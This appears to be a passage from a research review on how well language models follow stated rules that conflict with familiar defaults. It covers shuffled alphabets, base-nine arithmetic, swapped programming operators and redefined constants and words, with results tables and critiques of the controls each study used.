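In a longer study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) reject the counting explanation. They argue that a solver needs to know only which letter comes next, not that b is the sixth letter. Their comprehension checks seem to support this. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 named the next letter correctly at least 99% of the time, however many letters had moved.

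But the next-letter check covers only half of the puzzle. Before changing the second string, the solver has to work out how far a letter moved in the first. That is close to the question on which GPT-4 scored 10.8%. A model could name the next letter and still fail to notice that a letter had moved by one.

Lewis and Mitchell also object that turning letters into numbers violates the spirit of these puzzles, whose designers wanted to keep arithmetic out. Webb and colleagues answer that people, too, solve unfamiliar problems by recasting them as familiar ones, and that GPT-4 did so without being told to. The objection matters less for whether GPT-4 follows rules than for whether it makes analogies as people do, because its programs looked letters up in the stated alphabet.

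The critics have better evidence against the counting explanation in a different puzzle, the digit matrix, which Webb's team invented for their original study. It is a three-by-three grid of digits with one missing, normally at the bottom right. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the gap elsewhere, the accuracy of GPT-4 (June 2023) fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people's accuracy rose from 71.5% to 77.1%. GPT-4 could identify the gap in all nine positions, and finding the missing digit does not require locating letters in a long list. Replacing the digits with symbols, however, barely lowered GPT-4's accuracy, to 79.2%, so it was not simply reproducing familiar digit patterns.

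The critics showed that GPT models of 2022 and 2023, working unaided, depended on familiar arrangements far more than people did. The reply showed that GPT-4's low scores with the shuffled alphabet came largely from trouble handling the list, so those scores did not prove that the model couldn't see the analogy. If GPT-4 had kept to the ordinary alphabet, a code tool would not have helped, because the model would have looked the letters up in the wrong list.

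Most of this evidence comes from GPT models. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (2026) extends the shuffled-alphabet test to other model families and still treats the question as open.

### Rival explanations and their controls

Similar doubts apply to any changed-rule test. For each doubt, a control (an extra comparison) would help to confirm it or rule it out.

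| Possible explanation | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The changed task needs more steps | Versions matched for difficulty | The gap closes |
| The model did not understand the rule | Comprehension check | The model fails the check |
| The model had too little room to work | Step-by-step reasoning, worked examples or a code tool | The gap closes |
| The change makes the task harder for people too | Human baseline | People's accuracy falls by a similar amount |
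| The model succeeded without using the rule | Versions with the rule deleted or shuffled | Accuracy stays the same |

### More steps

Wu and colleagues tried to make their default and changed versions equally hard, but they concede that this is not always possible and that there may be no objective measure of difficulty. For instance, one could argue that base eleven is harder than base ten because it has an extra digit, or that base nine is harder because its sums are longer on average.

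Among all pairs of two-digit numbers, 61% have a three-digit sum in base nine, barely more than the 60% in base ten. Excluding base-nine sums without a carry raises the base-nine share to 81%. But about three quarters of base-ten sums also involve a carry, and GPT-4 got nearly all of those right, so longer answers and extra carries can hardly explain a 60-point gap.

The melody task is harder to interpret, because a model asked for a note of a tune in an unusual key might recall the tune in its usual key and then transpose it, as musicians often do. That takes two steps instead of one. Wu and colleagues reply that the model could also work directly in the new key, and that relying on two steps may itself be a sign of overfitting to the usual key. This is reasonable, but it changes what the gap in scores means, because a model that recalls a tune in C major and transposes it correctly has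 followed the stated rule.

The shuffled alphabet has the same ambiguity. Both alphabets are lists of 26 letters, and the ordinary one is easier only for a solver who knows it by heart, so "the model relies on memory" and "the changed task is harder" can describe the same fact. What the model has memorized matters more. A model that relies on knowing the order of the alphabet, as people do, may still have a method that works with a new order, but a model that had memorized answers to the puzzles would have no method to carry over.

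A good matched test changes how familiar the conditions are but keeps the steps the same. The comparison of bases eight and nine nearly does this, and the 2023 models did better in base eight, which is more common. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) uses the same questions for an original data table and a version with altered values. For GPT-5.4-Mini, the gap between scores on the two versions was 0 points when the answer was in a single cell, 10.13 points at the next level of difficulty and 18.92 points at the hardest.

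The paper concludes that models fall back on familiar knowledge as the reasoning gets harder. Memory may also raise the score on the original table, because a model that makes a reasoning error can still recall the right answer. The altered table added no steps, but the gap between the scores grew with the number of steps that both versions required.

The gap can also understate a model's reliance on familiar conditions. Wu and colleagues say they can't know how often their changed conditions appear in training data. Drawings of rotated objects probably exist online, for example, so a model may have been trained on both the changed task and the default. The gap might be larger under conditions absent from the training data. Extra difficulty in the changed task would instead widen the gap beyond what memorization explains, so the gap is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the effect of memorization.

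### A rule the model did not understand

Passing a comprehension check makes misunderstanding less likely, but the results can be uneven. When Lewis and Mitchell asked GPT-3.5 which letter came before another, it was right on 49% of the pairs affected by a two-letter change to the alphabet and 92% of those affected by a ten-letter change. The first figure comes from only 28 pairs, but the difference suggests that a model may be more likely to use the default order when the alphabet looks almost normal than when it is obviously strange.

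Hodel and West used a weaker check. They gave GPT-3 the same kinds of puzzle in the shuffled alphabet, but with one-letter steps. GPT-3 was less accurate than in the ordinary alphabet, though for most kinds of change it kept at least 30% of its original accuracy. This check was a milder version of the full task rather than a separate, easier question, so GPT-3 could still have failed either by not following the shuffled order or by making a mistake while working out the answer.

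When a model fails its check, Wu and colleagues argue that the gap in scores is often too large for misunderstanding alone to explain. They reasonably add that a model that passes the check under the default rule but fails it under the changed one also shows signs of overfitting. However, they acknowledge that an imperfect check can't fully distinguish missing a rule from failing to apply it.

### Too little room to work

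Lewis and Mitchell cut off each model's answer at the first closing bracket, as Webb's team had done in the original study, so the models had to answer at once. The human participants were expected to take 20 to 30 minutes to solve 14 puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell defend the simple prompt because the original claim was about problems that a model solves without preparation. The prompt is therefore a fair test of the 2022 claim, but a poor measure of what a model can do when it can reason first. They left testing models trained for reasoning to future work.

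Wu and colleagues accept that a better prompt might close the gap, but think it unlikely because the gap appeared across so many tasks and prompts. Their base-eight result is a partial counterexample, since a single worked example nearly closed the gap there.

A code tool is a more powerful control, but it can replace the skill under test. If a model writes a program to add in base nine, it has understood the instruction, but the answer doesn't test the model's own arithmetic. Webb and colleagues mostly avoid this problem because, by their account, GPT-4 used code only to convert letters into positions and had to find the analogy itself.

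### People find changed rules harder too

Wu and colleagues could only suppose that people with enough time would cope with changed rules. The letter-string studies tested this, but they compared accuracy rather than speed, so people may still have slowed down. People stayed accurate on the simplest puzzles when the alphabet was unfamiliar, but not under every change. Webb and colleagues found that people did significantly worse with two-letter steps than with one-letter steps, whereas Hodel and West's students had coped with the wider step.

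People also struggled when the second string had a different form from the first. In their longer study, Lewis and Mitchell tested 263 participants on puzzles with up to three such differences, such as a reversed order or letters in groups. These are the percentages correct, averaged over all the alphabets they used at each level:

| Differences in form | People | GPT-3 (2022) | GPT-3.5 (2023) | GPT-4 (2023) |
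|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 48.8 | 35.0 | 45.2 |
| One | 35.8 | 33.3 | 17.5 | 27.1 |
| Two | 31.7 | 19.4 | 13.1 | 21.9 |
| Three | 26.0 | 16.0 | 7.8 | 19.5 |

On puzzles with one difference, GPT-3 looks nearly as good as people, but at that level it was not tested on the symbol puzzles, which people found especially hard. On puzzles with three differences, neither people nor models did much worse in unfamiliar alphabets, perhaps because they were already getting most of the puzzles wrong. The contrast between people and models is therefore clearest on the easy puzzles.

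*Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (2026) reports that children and adults easily transferred their analogy solving to unfamiliar domains, while the language models did not. But familiar content helps people too. In a *PNAS Nexus* study, Lampinen and colleagues found that both people and models generally reasoned more accurately when a problem's content agreed with what they believed.

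Hodel and West warn against reading too much into such comparisons. Adults would probably beat children on these puzzles, but nobody would conclude that children can't reason. Hodel and West use the human scores only to check that their puzzles are fair. The same check is useful for a changed-rule test. If people who understand the rule can apply it about as well as the default, the change has not made the task much harder for them.

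### Deleting or shuffling the rule

A high score can also be misleading, because a model may reach the right answer without using the rule. *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) studies a model that scores a list of possible actions instead of writing text. In the "cacheable" version, the system processes each action once and stores the result for reuse. This saves time, but the model no longer reads the action together with the rule.

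The researchers trained this version on pairs of situations that differed in one fact. In one example, the policy is to release a payment unless the request is past the deadline. One request arrives on time and the other late, so the correct actions differ. After training, the model got both situations right in 98.7% of 150 new pairs, up from 30%.

However, the policy is the same for both requests, so the model could have learned that "past the deadline" usually goes with a refusal, without using the policy. Rajput and colleagues say the decisive control is to keep the facts and possible actions fixed and change only the stated rule, so that the correct action changes. They would compare the results with versions in which the rule is missing or shuffled. They have not yet run this control, so they do not describe their result as rule following.

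The same control would work for arithmetic. With the base-nine rule in the prompt, 27+62 is 100. If the tester deletes the rule, a model should answer 89. If it still answers 100, something else in the prompt reveals the base. The tester can also shuffle the rules by swapping them between items. If this sum receives the base-eight rule, the answer should change to 111.

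## Programs in which familiar operators swap meanings

Programming languages suit this kind of control because a tester can write out every rule of a small language and then attach the rules to different symbols. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* with a benchmark, PLSemanticsBench. A typical prompt contains the grammar of a simplified version of C, the complete formal rules for running it, a program, and an instruction to use only those rules. In the main task, the model predicts the final value of every variable, and one wrong value makes the whole answer wrong. These prompts define the whole language in formal notation, whereas ThonPy, the one-based Python variant, came with a single change described in English.

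Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first posted the benchmark in October 2025, so its eleven models date from 2024 and 2025.

### Swapped operators and unfamiliar symbols

The benchmark has two changed-rule versions. In the swapped version, + and − exchange meanings, and so do * and /, > and <, >= and <=, == and !=, and the signs for "and" and "or". These swaps affect 12 of the language's 15 operators. Keywords such as *while* and *break* keep their usual meanings.

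The other version keeps the rules the same but replaces all 15 operators and the keywords for loops and conditions with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script. These letters rarely appear in models' training data, and certainly not as arithmetic signs.

In both versions, a model has to look up what each symbol means, but only the swapped version uses symbols whose familiar meanings are now wrong. If models failed only because the language was new, they should do at least as badly with the unfamiliar symbols, which replace more of the language. If they do worse with the swapped operators, the difference probably comes from a conflict with their priors.

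A short program shows what the swap does:

```
x = 6 + 2;
if (x > 5) y = x * 2;
else y = x - 1;
```

Under the normal rules, x is 8. Since 8 is greater than 5, y is 8 × 2, or 16. With unfamiliar symbols for the same operations, y is still 16.

Under the swapped rules, + subtracts, so x is 4. The sign > now means "less than", and 4 is less than 5, so the first branch runs. There * divides, so y is 4 ÷ 2, or 2. If a model forgets one of the new meanings, it gets a different answer:

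| New meaning forgotten | x | Condition | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 < 5, true | 4 ÷ 2 = 2 |
| + | 8 | 8 < 5, false | 8 + 1 = 9 |
| > | 4 | 4 > 5, false | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| * | 4 | 4 < 5, true | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| All of them | 8 | 8 > 5, true | 8 × 2 = 16 |

The answer shows which rule the model failed to apply if it made only one mistake, but can be ambiguous if it made more. For example, a model that uses the usual meanings of both + and * also gets 9, because the branch containing * never runs.

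A model reaches the default answer, 16, only if it uses the familiar meanings of three operators instead of the new ones. With twelve operators changed at once, the share of default answers can therefore miss many cases where a model uses the familiar meanings of only some operators.

### Whether the models could read the rules

Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote the rules in two notations used by programming-language specialists. Small-step semantics breaks execution into tiny steps, with separate rules for working out the left side of a sum, working out the right side, and adding the results. The K framework uses larger steps, with one rule for the whole addition. The full rulebook has 78 rules in small-step notation and 36 in K.

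A model might fail only because it can't read such notation, so the team first tested comprehension. In one half of the test, the model read an English description and chose the matching formal rule from five options. In the other half, it read a rule and chose the description. Each half had 200 questions for each version of the language. The wrong options were usually closely related to the right one, such as the rule for working out the left side of a sum when the answer was the rule for adding.

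Most models scored near the maximum in all versions, including the swapped one. The exceptions were GPT-4o-mini and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which reached only about 80–90% when choosing small-step rules from descriptions. They mostly confused neighbouring rules for the same kind of operation.

The check makes it unlikely that the notation itself caused the large losses described below. But recognizing one rule in a list of five, as the check requires, is much easier than applying dozens of rules in sequence.

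### Results on short programs

The main comparison uses 162 programs that people adapted from coding exercises. Their median length is 19 lines. The table gives the percentage of programs for which the model predicted every final value correctly. Where there are two figures, the first is for rules written in K and the second is for small-step rules.

| Model | No rules in the prompt | Normal | Swapped | Unfamiliar symbols |
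|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, step by step (2024) | 68 | 78 / 65 | 2 / 3 | 38 / 27 |
| QwQ 32B (2025) | 93 | 98 / 98 | 71 / 7 | 82 / 86 |
| o3-mini (2025) | 94 | 100 / 100 | 41 / 63 | 84 / 95 |
| GPT-5-mini (2025) | 100 | 99 / 100 | 79 / 79 | 94 / 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 93 | 100 / 99 | 97 / 98 | 94 / 100 |

All but the first are reasoning models. They scored at least 93% with no rules in the prompt, because they had already learned how C works. A high score under the normal rules is therefore weak evidence that a model is following the rulebook.

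For every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro, swapped operators lowered scores more than unfamiliar symbols did in both notations. With K rules, o3-mini lost 16 points with unfamiliar symbols and 59 with swapped operators. It could evidently apply most of the rules when they used unfamiliar symbols, so novelty explains only a small part of its loss under the swap.

GPT-4o-mini lost 40 points with unfamiliar symbols and 76 with swapped operators, again using K rules. Step-by-step prompting raised its score from 26% to 78% under the normal rules but lowered it from 6% to 2% under the swapped ones. This suggests that step-by-step prompting can make a model better at following the wrong rules. A model that ran every program carefully in ordinary C would produce this pattern, but the accuracy figures don't show how many of the wrong answers came from using the default operators. All four non-reasoning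 models scored 8% or less under the swap, with or without step-by-step prompting.

The strict scoring makes these failures look more complete than they were. GPT-4o-mini, working step by step, still got about 30% of the individual variables right under the swap. Many of those variables probably just hold a number the program assigns to them, so the swap doesn't affect them.

Each prompt also included a worked example in which a short program adds 10 and 23 to get 33. The template has a slot for the addition sign, so the swapped version apparently used a minus sign to get 33. If so, the models that failed under the swap had seen an example of one of the new meanings.

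The paper's title fairly describes most of the eleven models, but not Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lost at most 3 points on short programs under the swap. This is strong evidence that a language model can override its priors about operators to follow stated rules.

Models read text in chunks called tokens, and a rare letter can take up several tokens, which makes the prompt longer and perhaps harder to read. To check whether the unfamiliar letters caused this problem, Thimmaiah and colleagues reran the test on GPT-4o-mini with symbols that each occupy one token. With step-by-step prompting, accuracy under small-step rules was 21.8% with the original letters and 19.3% with the new symbols. Under K rules, it was 18.1% and 16.9%, respectively. These scores are lower than those in the main comparison, but the single-token symbols didn't help in either notation, so the letters' long encodings can't be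 the main problem.

### The same swap in two notations

When the operators' meanings were swapped, QwQ 32B scored 71% with the rules written in K and 7% with the rules written in small-step notation. It read both notations well enough to score 98% under the normal rules, and it scored 82% and 86% with unfamiliar symbols. The choice of notation made a large difference only when the rules contradicted the operators' usual meanings.

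Each figure is an average of three runs, and QwQ's scores under the swap varied little between them. The result also held on longer programs, described below, where QwQ scored 31% under the swap with K rules and 4% with small-step rules.

The way the rules are printed may be a cause. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) reproduces some of the rules in both notations. The small-step rules use the same signs for the program's operators and for ordinary arithmetic. After the swap, the rule for + turns v1 + v2 into v3, where v3 = v1 − v2. The minus sign means ordinary subtraction, but a model that applied the swap to it as well would add, as in normal C. The K rules label the ordinary operation "Int", which makes this confusion less likely.

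This explanation is a guess, and it doesn't fit o3-mini, which did better under the swap with small-step rules (63%) than with K rules (41%). GPT-5-mini scored 79% with both. Neither notation is easier for every model, so a test that states its rule in only one way may give a score far below or above how well a model can follow that rule.

### Longer programs

Thimmaiah and colleagues also used two sets of harder programs. One contains 165 solutions to competition problems, which a language model translated into the simplified C. Their median length is 106 lines. The other contains 165 programs from a fuzzer, a tool that writes random but valid programs and that engineers normally use to test compilers. These have a median of 794 lines, with loops and conditions nested many levels deep. The team ran only the three models that had done best on the short programs. The scores are again for K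 and small-step rules:

| Programs | Model (2025) | Normal | Swapped | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | QwQ 32B | 83 / 82 | 31 / 4 | 61 / 63 |
| Translated | GPT-5-mini | 96 / 95 | 76 / 65 | 86 / 90 |
| Translated | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 / 94 | 85 / 87 | 91 / 93 |
| Generated | QwQ 32B | 16 / 15 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 1 |
| Generated | GPT-5-mini | 51 / 55 | 14 / 17 | 23 / 23 |
| Generated | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69 / 69 | 26 / 39 | 49 / 47 |

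Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap under the swap was 1 to 3 points on short programs, but on the generated programs it was 43 points with K rules and 30 with small-step rules. A test of only short programs would have suggested that the model had no trouble with swapped operators.

Under the swap, Gemini scored 85–87% on the translated programs and 26–39% on the generated ones. The number of steps alone doesn't explain this gap. Much of the generated code never executes, so the generated programs take a median of 190 steps to run, compared with 180 for the translated ones. But the generated programs are harder to follow, and their conditions often combine several comparisons, so each step can involve more swapped operators. As in the short program above, one mistake on a comparison can send the model into the wrong branch, after which even correct arithmetic gives the wrong result.

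The strict scoring matters here too. Under the swapped rules, Gemini got an average of 53% of the variables in each generated program right with K rules and 71% with small-step rules, compared with 94–95% under the normal rules. Its accuracy fell a lot, but it still partly followed the rules.

The contrast between conflict and novelty is also weaker in the generated programs. Unfamiliar symbols lowered Gemini's score by about 20 points and GPT-5-mini's by about 30, though they had made very little difference to either model on short programs. Looking up every symbol in a rulebook seems to become much harder when there are hundreds of lines to read.

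### Choosing rules and writing out every step

Two further tasks test the steps of running a program instead of the result. In the rule-selection task, the model is given a single statement and the current values of the variables, and must list, in order, the numbered rules needed to run the statement. One example is a loop that repeats while n is at most 0, with n equal to 100. In small-step notation, the model must list six rules, for entering the loop, starting to check its condition, moving to the left side of the comparison, looking up n, evaluating the comparison as false and leaving the loop.

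The swap lowered scores less here than in the final-state task. QwQ fell from 49% to 44% with small-step rules, whereas on final states it had fallen from 98% to 7%. With K rules, QwQ fell from 92% to 85% on this task. GPT-5-mini rose from 80% to 81% with small-step rules, and Gemini rose from 94% to 96%. Among the stronger models, o3-mini dropped the most, from 93% to 65% with K rules.

Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude that priors about symbols dominate even this small task. That seems too strong for the small-step results, where most models did little or no worse under the swap. A model can often find the right rule by searching the rulebook for the symbol in the program, without calculating with its new meaning. QwQ may have found the swapped rules about as often as the normal ones, then fallen back on the usual meanings when it had to use them. GPT-4 did much the same with the compass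 directions in the 2023 room task.

In the full-trace task, the model has to write out every rule it applies and the value of every variable after each step. A single error anywhere makes the answer wrong. Only four of the eleven models got any of the short programs right. These are their scores with K and small-step rules:

| Model (2025) | Normal | Swapped | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
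| QwQ 32B | 18 / 0 | 16 / 0 | 15 / 0 |
| o3-mini | 19 / 5 | 3 / 3 | 13 / 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 / 17 | 14 / 15 | 17 / 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 / 32 | 25 / 35 | 25 / 35 |

Scores were already very low under the normal rules, where the rulebook agrees with the models' priors. Most of the failures must therefore come from something other than the swapped meanings, such as the difficulty of producing a long, exact record without a slip. This weakens the paper's claim that the results show models can't keep following supplied rules for long. Only o3-mini with K rules scores much lower with the swap. Gemini's 3-point gain under the changed small-step rules, which the paper singles out, amounts to only about five programs.

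### Predicting whether a program will fail

The full-trace results did not show whether models struggle with the rules or just with long answers. Marinov and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the one behind PLSemanticsBench, designed a task with a very short answer. The model predicts whether a program will run successfully or stop with an error and, if there is an error, names the rule the program breaks.

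They took 491 of the benchmark's programs and made five faulty copies of each. One copy has a *break* outside any loop, and another has a *continue* outside any loop. The other three divide by zero, take a remainder after dividing by zero, or use a variable that doesn't exist. The team tested open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. These are the scores of the three strongest on the short programs, with K and small-step rules:

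| Model | Normal | Swapped | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 99 / 98 | 77 / 71 | 98 / 88 |
| Ministral 3 14B, step by step | 99 / 99 | 79 / 78 | 91 / 89 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, step by step | 99 / 97 | 81 / 78 | 72 / 68 |

On the final-state test, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B scored 21% under the swap with K rules and 3% with small-step rules. Its scores here are much higher, at 77% and 71%, but most of the questions in this test don't depend on the swap. Of the five errors, only division by zero involves an operator whose meaning changes.

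The team rewrote the programs to match the new symbols, so a division by zero under the swapped rules would look like 3045 * 0. A model that still reads * as multiplication will miss the error. Division-by-zero programs make up a sixth of the test, so a model that missed all of them would lose about 17 points. DeepSeek-Qwen lost 22 and 27 points. Marinov and colleagues found that accuracy on division by zero fell under the swap, and they suggest a bias towards the usual meaning of the division sign. A model may therefore fail often on the few questions that test the changed rule and still show only a modest overall drop, as happened with ThonPy.

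Across all the models, unfamiliar symbols lowered scores more than swapped operators did, the reverse of the main PLSemanticsBench result. The median loss on short programs was 32 points with unfamiliar symbols and 19 with swapped operators. The choice of errors probably explains much of this. The swap doesn't change *break* and *continue*, but the unfamiliar-symbol version replaces both, and the models became especially bad at spotting them outside loops. Weaker models also had more trouble with unfamiliar symbols. When Ministral 3 14B answered directly, it fell from 90% to 32% with unfamiliar symbols and K rules, but only to 75% with swapped operators. The two strongest models in the table still did worse with swapped operators than with unfamiliar symbols.

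Some of the errors came from naming the wrong rule. In a five-line program that takes a remainder after dividing by zero, DeepSeek-Qwen recognized the problem but cited rule 24 instead of rule 23, so its answer counted as wrong. More often, the strongest models declared a faulty program valid.

On the generated programs, DeepSeek-Qwen scored 89% and 90% under the normal rules, but 58% and 57% under the swap. Asking for a short answer therefore didn't remove the effect of program length.

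### Models of 2026

Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026) ran a related test on newer models in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, using two small languages they defined. The first replaces the signs for arithmetic, comparison and logic with unfamiliar ones, such as a square for addition. The second uses the same unfamiliar signs and also inverts conditions, so that an "if" statement runs its second branch when the condition is true and a loop repeats while its condition is false. With ordinary operators, inverting the condition in the program above would change y from 16 to 7.

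Each model received 100 pairs of programs in each language and had to predict each program's output. It also listed the rules it had applied, and the researchers scored that list from 0 to 100 on how well it matched the correct one.

| Model (2026) | Both outputs correct, unfamiliar signs | Both outputs correct, conditions also inverted | Rule match, unfamiliar signs | Rule match, conditions also inverted |
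|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100 | 99 | 100.0 | 97.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96 | 93 | 99.8 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 96 | 91 | 97.8 | 70.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83 | 73 | 95.4 | 87.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72 | 55 | 93.8 | 58.8 |

GPT-6.1 Sol made almost no errors in either language, while GLM-5.3 lost 17 points when the conditions were inverted. Models released in 2026 therefore still differ in how well they follow rules that contradict their priors.

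This is a milder test than swapping + and − because the second language calls its inverted statements "if_in" and "while_in", names that signal a change. The programs are also short, with a median of 42 statements in each pair, so the results don't show how these models would handle hundreds of lines of generated code with swapped operators.

Inverted conditions also made the models worse at judging whether two programs were equivalent. All the pairs were equivalent, so the models erred only when they reported a difference that didn't exist. Average accuracy fell from 96.2% to 85.0%, and GPT-6 Luna's fell from 91% to 66%.

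Inverting the conditions changed the lists of rules more than the outputs. Claude Opus 5.5 got both outputs right for 93% of the pairs with inverted conditions, but its rule match fell by 23 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that inverted conditions make the models' reasoning about rules less reliable. Some of the mismatch may come from labelling, because a model could turn an inverted condition back into an ordinary one, run the program correctly and then name the rule for the ordinary branch.

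## Words and symbols redefined in the prompt

Redefining one familiar word or symbol and then asking about it is a simpler test than a program with swapped operators, which changes a dozen symbols at once. The best-known example is Redefine, a winning task in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports the contest's results.

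### The first digit of π

A typical Redefine prompt reads "Redefine π as 462. Q: What is the first digit of π?" Testers compare the probabilities the model gives to two continuations, "4" and "3", and count the more probable one as its choice, so guessing would score 50%. The task has 1,244 items, and people who checked a sample agreed with the intended answer every time.

With only two options, every wrong answer is the default answer, so the default-answer share is always 100% and can't distinguish a model that reverts to the usual π from one that guesses. Only a score well below 50% is clear evidence of reverting.

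McKenzie and colleagues tested several series of models, each in different sizes. In every series, the largest model did worse than the smallest, though the trend was noisy in between. The smallest models all scored above 50%, and more than half of the largest scored 50% or less. Most of these models had been trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions.

The proposed reason is that larger models have a stronger prior that π begins with 3, which makes the instruction harder to follow. If that is right, a small model's higher score is weak evidence of its ability to follow rules. The prompt contains the number 462, so a model that knew little about π and tended to repeat text it had just seen could choose "4" without understanding the word "redefine".

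### Whether the trend held in later models

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the contest's eleven winning tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters. On six tasks, accuracy fell with size and then rose again in the largest models. On Redefine, it kept falling unless the prompt included a solved example. These are the percentages correct:

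| Prompt | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| One solved example | 64.8 | 68.2 | 67.1 | 69.1 |
| One example with its reasoning | 47.8 | 62.5 | 64.8 | 71.4 |

Adding one example to the prompt raised the largest model's score by 25 points and removed the downward trend. Like GPT-4 in base eight, the model had an ability that the instruction alone often failed to elicit. The upward trend in the last row is less impressive than it looks, partly because the smallest model did badly when it had to reason.

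Wei and colleagues suggest that such tasks contain an easier "distractor" task, here using the symbol's common meaning. They propose that small models can do neither task and guess, medium-sized ones do the distractor task, and large ones learn to ignore it. This explanation doesn't fit Redefine well, since the smallest PaLM model scored 71.5%, far better than guessing.

The decline has not continued in the strongest models of 2026. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, gave the same 1,244 items to three current models. GPT-6 Astra followed the redefinition on 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on only 63.0%. When the redefinition was deleted as a control, Astra and Terra used the usual meaning about 98% of the time. The three models differ in training as well as size, so we can't isolate the current effect of size from their scores.

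### Redefined constants and units

Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Scale*, extended the idea to 15 constants, such as π and the speed of light, and to common units of measure. They gave each constant a value near the true one (π as 4.5), a distant one (500) or an unrealistic one (−10). They also swapped constants, for example redefining π as Planck's constant, a tiny number from quantum physics. The questions ranged from giving the first digit of π to multiplying π by 3 to calculating the Earth's surface area. One prompt about units defined a minute as 100 seconds and asked how many seconds a stopwatch counts in three and a half minutes. The correct answer is 350, but a model that defaults to 60-second minutes would answer 210.

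All 19 models, which date from 2025 or earlier, sometimes gave default answers. On the hardest questions about constants, larger models in the Llama 3 family gave more of them. The table counts free-form answers out of 15:

| Llama 3 model | Correct with no redefinition | Default answers after an unrealistic value | Default answers after replacement by a very different constant |
|---|---|---|---|
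| 8 billion parameters | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 70 billion | 12 | 2 | 5 |
| 405 billion | 11 | 4 | 8 |

Part of this rise is expected, because a model can give the default answer only if it can work it out, and the smallest model solved just 8 of the original problems. Dividing the last column by the first adjusts for this, and the share still rises, from 3 in 8 to 5 in 12 to 8 in 11. But the numbers are small, and the trend is missing from the easiest questions, such as the one about the first digit. On those, the three models gave 0, 1 and 0 default answers when the constants took unrealistic values. Stringli and colleagues conclude that larger models reason less flexibly, but these data support that only for hard questions.

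The answer format also mattered. With multiple-choice answers, the largest Llama model gave the default answer to 14 of the 15 hardest questions after a replacement, up from 8 when it wrote its own answer. Stringli and colleagues point out that the options show the model the default answer. Redefine also does this by including "3" as an option. Stringli and colleagues also found that replacing one constant with another produced more default answers than assigning a new number. They suspect that naming a second constant makes the model recall both familiar values.

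### Familiar associations behind correct answers

A word's old meaning can affect a model even when the model answers correctly. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) tests this with a prompt whose glossary defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks the model to name a word related to "doctor". The paper measures how much more likely the model is to answer "forest" than "hospital". In a control prompt, the glossary gives the same definition to a neutral word such as "class".

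With "doctor", the small model Gemma-2-2B-Instruct made "forest" about 3,000 times as probable as "hospital". With "class", the ratio was about 19 million, though both results would count the same in an accuracy score.

Wang tested 11 open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and the old associations interfered, on average, in all of them. The interference was generally greater for words with stronger familiar associations, though not when the glossary swapped opposites, such as "small" and "big". After allowing for other factors, larger models showed slightly less interference, the reverse of the Redefine trend.

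### How one sentence can undo a definition

A prompt that redefines a word usually then uses it, and that later use can matter as much as the definition. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) studied this in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. They tested all 870 ordered pairs of 30 common words. They illustrate the method with "mouse" and "letter", but their figures are averages over all the pairs.

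The researchers tell the model to interpret "letter" as "mouse", then give it an unfinished sentence such as "The cat chased the tiny gray" and record the probability of each possible next word. The instruction raised the probability of "letter" from 0% to 59% and lowered that of "mouse" from 18% to 2%, so the model responded to the definition.

They then placed one more sentence between the instruction and the unfinished one. Without a redefinition, such sentences had almost no effect. After a redefinition, the effect depended on how the sentence related to it:

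| Instruction | Next sentence | Relation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read "letter" as "mouse" | The letter eats crumbs | Reinforcing | Almost none |
| Read "letter" as "mouse" | The mouse eats crumbs | Competing | Preference returns to "mouse" |
| Read "mouse" as "letter" | The letter eats crumbs | Contradicting | Preference flips, much as if the instruction had been the other way round |
| Read "mouse" as "letter" | The mouse eats crumbs | Compatible | Preference for "mouse" weakens but does not flip |

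In the reinforcing case, the instruction makes "letter" a word for an animal, the mouse, and the sentence uses it that way. In the competing case, the instruction again makes "letter" a word for the animal, but the sentence still calls it a mouse. In the contradicting case, the instruction gives "mouse" the meaning of "letter", but the sentence does the reverse and uses "letter" for the animal. In the compatible case, the instruction makes "mouse" a word for something one posts, and the sentence shows that it can still mean the animal too. Goworek and Dubossarsky suggest that this second use weakens the link between "mouse" and its new meaning.

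Four other wordings of the instruction, tried on 56 pairs, gave the same general pattern. But all the results come from one 2024 model, which had to supply the next word without reasoning first. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on Redefine doesn't settle how it would respond here, because Redefine has no later sentence that competes with the definition.

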